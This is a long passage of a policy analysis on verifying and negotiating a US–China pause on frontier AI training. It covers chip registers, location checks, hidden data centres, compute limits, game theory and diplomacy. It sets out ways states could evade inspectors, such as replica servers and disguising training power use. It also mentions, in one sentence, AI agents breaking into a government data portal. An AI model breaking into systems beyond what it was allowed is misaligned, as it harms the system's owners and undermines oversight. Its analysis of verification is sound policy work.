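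New chips are much easier to track. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to a registered data centre. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* presents these bottlenecks as the reason a pause is enforceable. That is a good argument for chips not yet made, but the bottlenecks don't help inspectors find the millions already in use.

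### How would inspectors count the chips?

Inspectors would visit a data centre and compare a random sample of chip serial numbers with the register. The sample can be small. If an operator has secretly moved 1% of its chips elsewhere, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, even in a very large data centre.

The operator might replace missing equipment with fakes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom American prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing equipment. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper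 recommends that inspectors test whether machines work, look for tampered stickers and check the identity of their hosts. Those precautions would probably have exposed this scheme, but a government could stage a much more convincing one.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. An owner who had smuggled those chips abroad could not do so. They rate this method as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

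A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method can't locate chips that are in storage or on a ship, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to sign replies from another machine.

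Avellar and Grunewald think location checks could be working in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years. They have different opponents in mind. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, and Scher and Thiergart want a system that can withstand the most capable governments. An international pause would need the stronger system.

### How would they know what the chips were doing?

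Even if no chips were missing, some could still be used to train a forbidden model, so data-centre operators would also have to account for their computing time.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 6% of its chip-hours in a year. To prove that it had not done such a run, the operator would have to account for about 94% of those chip-hours. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft treaty, the operator would have to account for more than 99%.

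Inspectors could check the logs by repeating part of a declared job in a data centre that both countries trust. If the results match, the chips probably did what the operator said. In principle, the trusted computers would reveal only whether the results matched, so neither country would learn the other's secrets. But nobody has built such a data centre, and both governments would have to believe that no supplier had hidden a weakness in the centre's hardware.

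Measuring electricity use and network traffic from outside the machines is less intrusive. Researchers have identified AI jobs this way, but not when a government was trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and answering users' questions uses 20%. A cheat could make the two look alike by slowing the training to 20%. The run would take twice as long, but a determined government might well accept that. Inspectors could make this harder by briefly examining the code for a permitted job, recording its pattern of power use and traffic, and looking for departures from that pattern.

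Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange when training a large model together. Inspectors could enforce this with modified network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code. By rough arithmetic, a group of 128 H100s would need six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁵.

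The limits would also prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video. The limits might stop working if developers switched to training methods that spend most of their computing power running the model, because those methods need less communication between groups.

Spreading training over many sites would make it much harder to account for chip use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, a country with a million H100s could fit a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP into 0.06% of its yearly chip time. Logs are unlikely to be that accurate, so inspectors would need either physical limits on the connections between sites or monitoring devices on the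 chips.

One design for such a device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). Engineers would put a small secure processor next to the AI chip and seal both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record what the chip does, restrict which other chips it communicates with, or stop it when its licence expires. Countries could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. However, each government would have to trust that the other had not built a secret way around the device.

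### Could a country hide a data centre?

A large AI data centre is easy to see from space, mainly because of its cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

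Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that detects data centres in satellite images. It found all the sites above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The next table combines their findings with the time each cluster would need for a forbidden run, assuming its chips work at half their rated speed.

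| Size of hidden cluster | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 2 days |
| 10,000 H100s | Mostly detectable, unless the owner disguises it | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 H100s | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 3 weeks | 8 months |
| 100 H100s | No distinctive sign from outside | 8 months | 6 years |

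The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in three weeks. Satellites are useful for spotting very large projects, but they alone can't enforce a limit this low.

Electricity records are similarly poor at revealing small data centres. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so investigators could check each of them, along with the cryptocurrency mines and factories that use power just as steadily. But a site drawing 100 kilowatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers.

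People may be the best source of information about small projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview those who matter most. Governments could also reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families might also help.

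Intrusive inspections also have precedents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can interview staff, and a member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. The host has no right to refuse, but no country has ever demanded such an inspection.

These methods work badly against a small, loyal team, and nobody knows how well they would work against a government that threatened its own scientists. If AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer people will be able to report it.

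### How fast would the limit have to fall?

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the limit is *C* and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years developers can stay within the limit and still build a model that once required *C* × *g*ᵗ. To keep capability at its original level, governments would have to lower the limit over time:

limit after *t* years = *C* / *g*ᵗ

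The published estimates of *g* vary widely, but three and six are both within the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. With a starting limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they give these results:

| | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| What 10²⁵ FLOP achieves after two years | What once took 9 × 10²⁵ | What once took 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Limit needed after two years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
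| Limit needed after five years | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Cut needed each month | 9% | 14% |
| Time for the limit to halve | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |

At the start, a violator would need about 1,300 H100s to break the limit within six months. After five years of threefold annual improvement, five H100s would be enough. With sixfold annual improvement, a single H100 could do it in a month. Newer chips would reduce these numbers further. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort. By then, a small office might have enough chips to break the limit.

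Starting with a higher limit would make verification easier. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A six-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly 130,000 H100s, which would be difficult to hide. But the largest runs so far have probably only just passed 10²⁶, so a limit of 10²⁷ would still let companies build considerably more powerful models. The advantage also wouldn't last long. If methods improved threefold a year and governments lowered the limit to match, then after little more than two years a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed it in a six-month run.

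Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have a panel of experts regularly test models for a broad range of abilities and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but if the panel met only once a year, the limit could become three to six times too loose between meetings. A treaty could avoid this by scheduling automatic monthly cuts and letting the panel adjust the rate.

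Governments could also try to slow improvements in methods, and MIRI's draft restricts research for this reason. Scher lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including automated reviews of companies' code and full-time auditors inside laboratories. The US has similarly stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Large companies could hardly carry on forbidden research under that much scrutiny, but small groups might. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

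A ban might still be fairly effective, because most people would obey the law, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so testing them properly takes more chips. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to 12% or less, and the limit would have to halve no more than about once every six years. That assumption is optimistic, since one good idea can matter more than a thousand mediocre ones and AI systems could replace many of the missing researchers. But the calculation shows how much a long pause depends on restricting research as well as chips.

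### What about models that already exist?

Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, for example with reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this. The draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and that many chips could perform 10²³ FLOP in about five months.

A pause can limit the size of new models much more reliably than it can prevent improvements to existing ones. Inspectors inside a company could review the tasks it trains its models on and stop any that teach forbidden skills, but they could not monitor training by someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model. To monitor every copy of a closed model, governments would have to keep its weights in a few secure data centres, and Scher and Thiergart note that protecting the weights from the most capable states could take many years.

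### Which methods are ready?

Most of the estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart, who have low confidence in them. The figures assume governments would treat the problem as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Method | Stage | Estimated time to deploy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | Available now | Under a year | Owners can leave things out |
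| Counting chips on site | Available now | Under a year | Fakes, and chips kept elsewhere |
| Satellite images | Available now | Under a year | Small or disguised sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Available now | Little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues | Small, loyal teams |
| Recognising jobs by their power use and traffic | Prototype | Under two years | Disguised training |
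| Location checks by signal delay | Prototype, built from existing parts | About one year against smugglers, two to four against states | Stolen keys, and chips that are offline |
| Repeating declared jobs in a trusted data centre | Proposal | Probably years | Chips that nobody declared |
| Tamper-proof devices on chips | Proposal | Two to five years | Chips that never receive one |

Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate is compatible with the "under a year" in this table because the two figures are for different levels of secrecy. Harack and colleagues want a system that can check even military computing without revealing what it does, and they judge that countries can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing to that standard. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. A country willing to show inspectors its code can prove much more,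 and much sooner, than one that isn't.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and computing logs. Companies already record most of this for their own use, so they could share it quickly. AI Frontiers plays down the loss of trade secrets, arguing that spies can steal them anyway.

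The proposal is a convincing way to check known companies, but a government may respond to the risk of theft by improving its security rather than letting its rival in. Inspectors would also see only the laboratories they knew about, so finding secret ones would still depend on chip records and satellites. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing anyone's secrets, though most still need development.

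Governments would also need inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, already struggles with a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. In September 2026, almost two years after Scher and Thiergart made their estimates, nobody was yet using signal delays to verify export controls. Their estimates start from when governments commit to the work, so the wait doesn't get shorter until they do.

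The main reports also share some authors. Aaron Scher, who led MIRI's draft treaty, helped write the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to that report and the RAND paper. The reports' agreement that verification is possible is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### What could happen in weeks, and what would take years?

A pause that covered only a handful of companies could start within weeks. The companies would stop their largest training runs, declare their main data centres and let inspectors read their existing logs. They could also switch off some chips if necessary, which would be easy to confirm because an idle chip draws almost no power. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with domestic rules, and a purely domestic pause would not need foreign inspectors.

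Over the following year, governments could register most large clusters, begin tracking new chips from the factory, train inspectors and open secure channels for whistleblowers. They could also start limiting the connections between groups of chips. By the end of that year, inspectors should be able to detect most attempts by a known company to train a very large model.

Fitting tamper-proof devices and building trusted data centres would take two to five years, and probably longer to do everywhere. Even chips with better built-in security would not make up most of the world's computing power until more than a year after production began. Countries would need this equipment to verify detailed rules without exposing their secrets. Scher and colleagues believe their draft would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

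### What could an imperfect pause achieve?

A pause could slow cheaters a great deal even if inspectors missed some cheating. Suppose a government hid 10,000 H100s but could not get more because inspectors were tracking new chips. Using all of them, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight months, or one of roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. Without a pause, if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would go from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in those two years, about eight times the size of the hidden run. Better methods would help the hidden project, but they would help developers in an open race at least as much.

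Weak checks can also add up. If interviews, intelligence work and chip records each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, and they worked independently, the project would have only a one in eight chance of staying secret for a year and one in 64 for two. A government that is good at hiding from one method is probably good at hiding from the others, so its real chances would be better. It would still have to weigh the potential gains against a substantial risk of exposure.

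These methods suit a pause of a year or two much better than one that lasts decades, because in a short pause inspectors could concentrate on a few companies and the largest data centres.

Inspectors will often find suspicious evidence that does not prove a violation, such as a few thousand missing chips or a week of unexplained computing. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how countries should respond to a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear agreements, countries can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An AI agreement could do the same, with a deadline for explaining what inspectors found and a penalty for missing it. Otherwise, a government that could not account for its chips could keep arguing about them until its training run had finished.

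## Would the United States and China agree to a pause?

Inspections would be useful only if the American and Chinese governments both wanted a pause, and each has good reason not to stop alone.

### When would each side stop?

Suppose each government can either pause or race. A country that races alone gains 20 points, and the other loses 20. If anyone loses control of AI, both countries lose 100 points. The chance of that is zero if both pause, 10% if one races and 15% if both race. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows each country's average result, with the American result first.

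| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, −30 | −15, −15 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China pauses, the United States gets 10 points by racing and nothing by pausing. If China races, the United States loses 15 points by racing and 30 by pausing. The same is true for China, so both race and lose 15 points, although both would do better if both paused.

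Both governments in this example already think that losing control would be five times as bad as losing the race. They race anyway, because a country that stops alone is sure to fall behind, while a loss of control is only a possibility. Now suppose they think that losing control would be 15 times as bad as losing the race, so that each would lose 300 points if it happened.

| | China pauses | China races |
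|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0, 0 | −50, −10 |
| **US races** | −10, −50 | −45, −45 |

Neither country now wants to race alone, but neither wants to pause alone either. Each prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If *D* is the cost of losing control and *x* is the chance that China pauses, the United States does better by pausing when:

*x* × (0.1*D* − 20) > (1 − *x*) × (20 − 0.05*D*)

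With *D* at 300, the United States should pause if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that China will. With *D* at 220, it would have to be more than 80% sure. Verification is most valuable when a country's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will pause, because verification can provide the confidence it lacks. If *D* is below 200, a country races even when it is certain that the other has stopped, and if *D* is above 400, it pauses whatever the other does.

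Both governments have to be worried enough to pause. If the United States puts the harm at 300 and China puts it at 100, China will race whatever the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, will race too. Real governments can change course from month to month, which makes cooperation easier than in this one-off game, provided they notice cheating before the cheater benefits.

American officials talk as if they were in the first game. In November, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, a pause would weaken the country's defences as well as its position in the race. Leaders don't always voice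 their fears in public, but neither government has said anything to suggest that it would stop if it could trust the other.

### What have the two governments agreed?

Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the United Nations in September 2026, but his government began negotiating with China about AI risks the same month. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

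Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal in 2026. If similar agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would struggle to convince Beijing that China was not under attack, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the agreement set no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

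Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require big AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. Some American states have such reporting laws, but the federal government does not. Even a hotline for AI incidents would therefore work better if both countries had mandatory standards.

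Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent did not expect the agreement to affect competition between the two countries.

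The understanding is vague. The American government hasn't said whether an officer could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting refers to keeping AI under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations, at least in Bessent's version, but it doesn't restrict the development of more powerful models.

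It is unclear whether the official dialogue took place in November as planned. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November, eight days after the presidents met. Neither government seems to have given an account of the meeting by early December. The two governments also count the rounds differently. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration described the November talks as the first.

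### What does China want?

Chinese officials support talks about AI risks, but their public statements on the dialogue don't ask for a pause. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, a goal that is hard to reconcile with Trump's position.

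Beijing also objects to Washington's use of security to justify trade restrictions. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that he wanted more cooperation on technology, including AI, and opposed defining security too broadly, according to Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*. Three days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry called the rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI on 1 December, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

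Chips would probably be the hardest part of negotiating a pause. If both countries paused today, the United States would keep its better models and its much larger stock of chips. China would presumably want something in return, most obviously better access to chips. But American officials would be reluctant to give a rival the means to catch up quickly if the pause collapsed. The current talks leave out export controls, which probably makes progress on hotlines easier, but talks on a pause could not leave them out.

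Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He says China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead.

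### How did earlier agreements come about?

Governments and scientists have paused or banned dangerous activities before. The quickest agreements were informal, and the ones that lasted took years.

| Precedent | Time needed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Ten weeks from the American offer to the start of talks | Two years and ten months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Almost five years from the start of talks | Still in force |
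| Pause on some genetic engineering, 1974 | No negotiation between governments | Seven months, until the Asilomar meeting |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years from the first scientific warning | Still in force |

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began. The talks opened on 31 October. After two more Soviet tests in the following days, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all stopped testing, without a signed agreement or inspectors. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb two months later. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It must have prepared for the series while the moratorium was still in force.

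The United States and China could start an informal pause quickly, but each side would have to watch for AI companies using the pause to prepare an enormous training run for the day it ended.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union. Negotiators in Moscow settled the text in less than two weeks. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because the negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. It lasted partly because countries could detect the banned tests from far away. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both sides kept developing weapons through underground tests.

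An AI treaty modelled on nuclear test bans might ban only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect, and allow research to continue. The comparison is imperfect because even a very large training run produces no fallout or shock wave for other countries to detect. The nuclear powers also controlled their own weapons programmes, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and would lobby against a halt.

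In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg acted on their own initiative, before governments did, and asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier work. Researchers largely complied because they knew one another, many depended on public grants, and there was little money to be made yet, whereas AI companies have billions of dollars at stake. Asilomar is also a poor model for restraint between rival states, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

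The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the protocol in 1987. It first required only a partial cut in CFCs, and later amendments banned them. Industry was developing substitutes, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed that somebody was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

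American officials had calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if other countries did nothing. Few people in the American or Chinese government believe that pausing frontier AI unilaterally would benefit their country. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage, and governments had 13 years to study the problem before they signed the Montreal Protocol.

### A treaty with a trigger

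A treaty could at first require less of both governments than a pause would. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, development would continue unless AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that an international network of these institutes oversee audits of every developer above a compute threshold. The audits would cover each developer's models, information security and risk management.

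The two governments should find this easier to sign than an immediate halt, because neither would have to give up its current projects. Each could also expect the other to stop if a serious danger appeared. In the second version of the game, that expectation could be enough to make both pause.

The United States and China would first have to agree on a limit on training compute. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals for international agreements and found limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 GPU running at half its rated speed would reach the lowest limit in about three weeks. The highest is 10,000 times larger. Some proposals set more than one limit, such as Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

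The decision to pause would be even harder. The first model to fail a test would probably belong to the leading country, which would have the most to lose by stopping. The treaty would need a rule for cases where that country's safety institute called the risk acceptable and the other country's institute disagreed. Scholefield and colleagues note that some researchers want developers to prove their models safe, in which case a disagreement would stop development. If the institutes had to prove danger instead, development would continue. The paper's list of existing institutes, from early 2025, includes none in China, and Beijing would be very unlikely to let a network without Chinese members halt work at Chinese companies.

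Better tests could narrow such disagreements. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's suggestion to run experiments whose results would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. A hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI lets people without training make a biological weapon. If American and Chinese scientists designed a trial together and agreed in advance which result would trigger a pause, neither government could easily dismiss the result. This might work for biological weapons, but nobody has proposed an equally clear trial for loss of control.

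### What could other countries do?

Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, doubts that the great powers can agree on any pause, even a conditional one. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that a pause requires each side to give up an advantage on faith. He prefers measures that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal force and a crisis hotline. Middle powers such as Australia could draft these measures in neutral language, so that neither great power would seem to give in to the other.

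Amir is probably right that a crisis line would enforce itself, since it costs almost nothing. A commitment to keep humans in control of weapons is less certain to do so. He writes that AI shortens crisis decisions from hours to minutes, and an army that fears being slower than its enemy may remove human control to save time.

Some middle powers have real leverage over a pause, although he treats them mainly as drafters. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and Malaysia and Singapore host many of the chips that Chinese companies rent. These countries could make sales or access depend on registration and inspection. Washington or Beijing might retaliate, so they would be safer acting together.

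Persuasion alone can take a long time. In 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing, four years before the moratorium and nine before the treaty.

### Would shared standards be easier?

Safety standards change the incentives because a country gives up much less by adopting them than by halting. In the first game, both countries race and each loses 15 points. Suppose a country loses one point by adopting a safety standard, but the standard reduces the chance of losing control by two percentage points, which is worth two points to it. The country gains by adopting the standard even if its rival doesn't. If both adopt it, the risk falls from 15% to 11%, and each loses 12 points instead of 15. Neither would lose anything under a mutual pause, so the easiest agreement to reach may leave most of the danger in place. A better standard would remove more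 of the danger, but if it also slowed a country much more, the temptation to cheat would return.

The two governments are closer to agreement on standards than on a pause. Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

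Exchanging practices falls far short of agreeing to binding rules. Each government might present its existing practice as the shared standard, which would change nothing. Tests for hacking or weapons skills can also reveal what a country's models can do, so officials may share only the harmless parts. They could begin with less sensitive rules, such as how to isolate AI agents during a test and how soon a company must report an escape. Both would also help in a later pause, because inspectors would need the same reports and contacts.

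Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). They could make the incident channel usable by agreeing there on what counts as an incident and naming the officials who would answer a call.

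## Who supports each policy, and who opposes both?

A treaty with China or a domestic law would need political support in Washington, where the argument over frontier AI doesn't follow party lines. A socialist senator and a former Trump strategist both want to slow AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for federal regulation, while investors and OpenAI's president have funded campaigns for lighter rules.

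| Group | What it wants | Main reasons | What it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressives around Sanders and Casar | A pause, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Lost jobs, the power of tech owners, loss of control | Seats in Congress and a national following |
| Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon | Presidential curbs on AI companies | Distrust of tech leaders, rivalry with China | An audience among Trump's voters |
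| PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI | A pause or ban, preferably worldwide | The risk of human extinction | Draft laws and treaties, famous signatories |
| House sponsors and state lawmakers | Mandatory standards | Severe risks that federal law doesn't cover | Bills, and state laws already in force |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Mandatory standards | Safety and commercial interest | Money, lobbyists and technical knowledge |
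| The White House and Republican leaders | Light national rules or self-regulation | The race with China | The veto and the federal agencies |
| Investors and trade groups | Light national rules | The cost of state laws, the value of their companies | Campaign money and lobbyists |

### Who wants a pause or a ban?

Sanders worries about losing control of AI, but he also expects it to eliminate tens of millions of jobs and complains that the public has had almost no say in its development. In June 2026 he proposed a national wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Proving a system safe would therefore answer only part of his objection, because a safe system could still make a few owners very rich and put many people out of work.

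Casar, a House Democrat who supports the ban, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI in mid-September.

Some conservatives share these fears but dislike the remedy. A free-market columnist who had fought Sanders over health care and climate policy wrote in *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* (The Blaze, December 2025) that he shared the senator's concerns about jobs, privacy and the power of tech companies. He was reluctant to call for new regulation but thought neither the market nor Congress could responsibly ignore AI.

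The campaign groups base their case on the danger of human extinction. MIRI wrote a treaty, ControlAI drafted a bill for the British Parliament, and PauseAI runs public campaigns. The Future of Life Institute publishes open letters and holds events. It can afford to because Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021.

A few people who build AI also support the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, expects the current path to most probably end in an existential catastrophe. Their support makes it harder to argue that the bill comes from people who don't understand the technology. But the Los Angeles Times report names only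 these two, while nearly 1,400 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for much less.

### Where did left and right agree at the Pro-Human Assembly?

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered nearly 300 people in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. The guests included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported beforehand that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, would take part.

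Sanders and then Bannon said that tech leaders had too much power and that the public hadn't agreed to what they were doing. In March, the institute had published 33 principles to guide the movement, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must answer for the effects of their products. Nearly everyone in the room could agree to these principles, partly because they don't specify what a law should forbid.

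Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a pause on advanced AI. Bannon thought Congress would take too long. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said, according to Stan. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips, technology and knowledge, and to send home Chinese nationals working in American labs. He insisted that his side were not "doomers".

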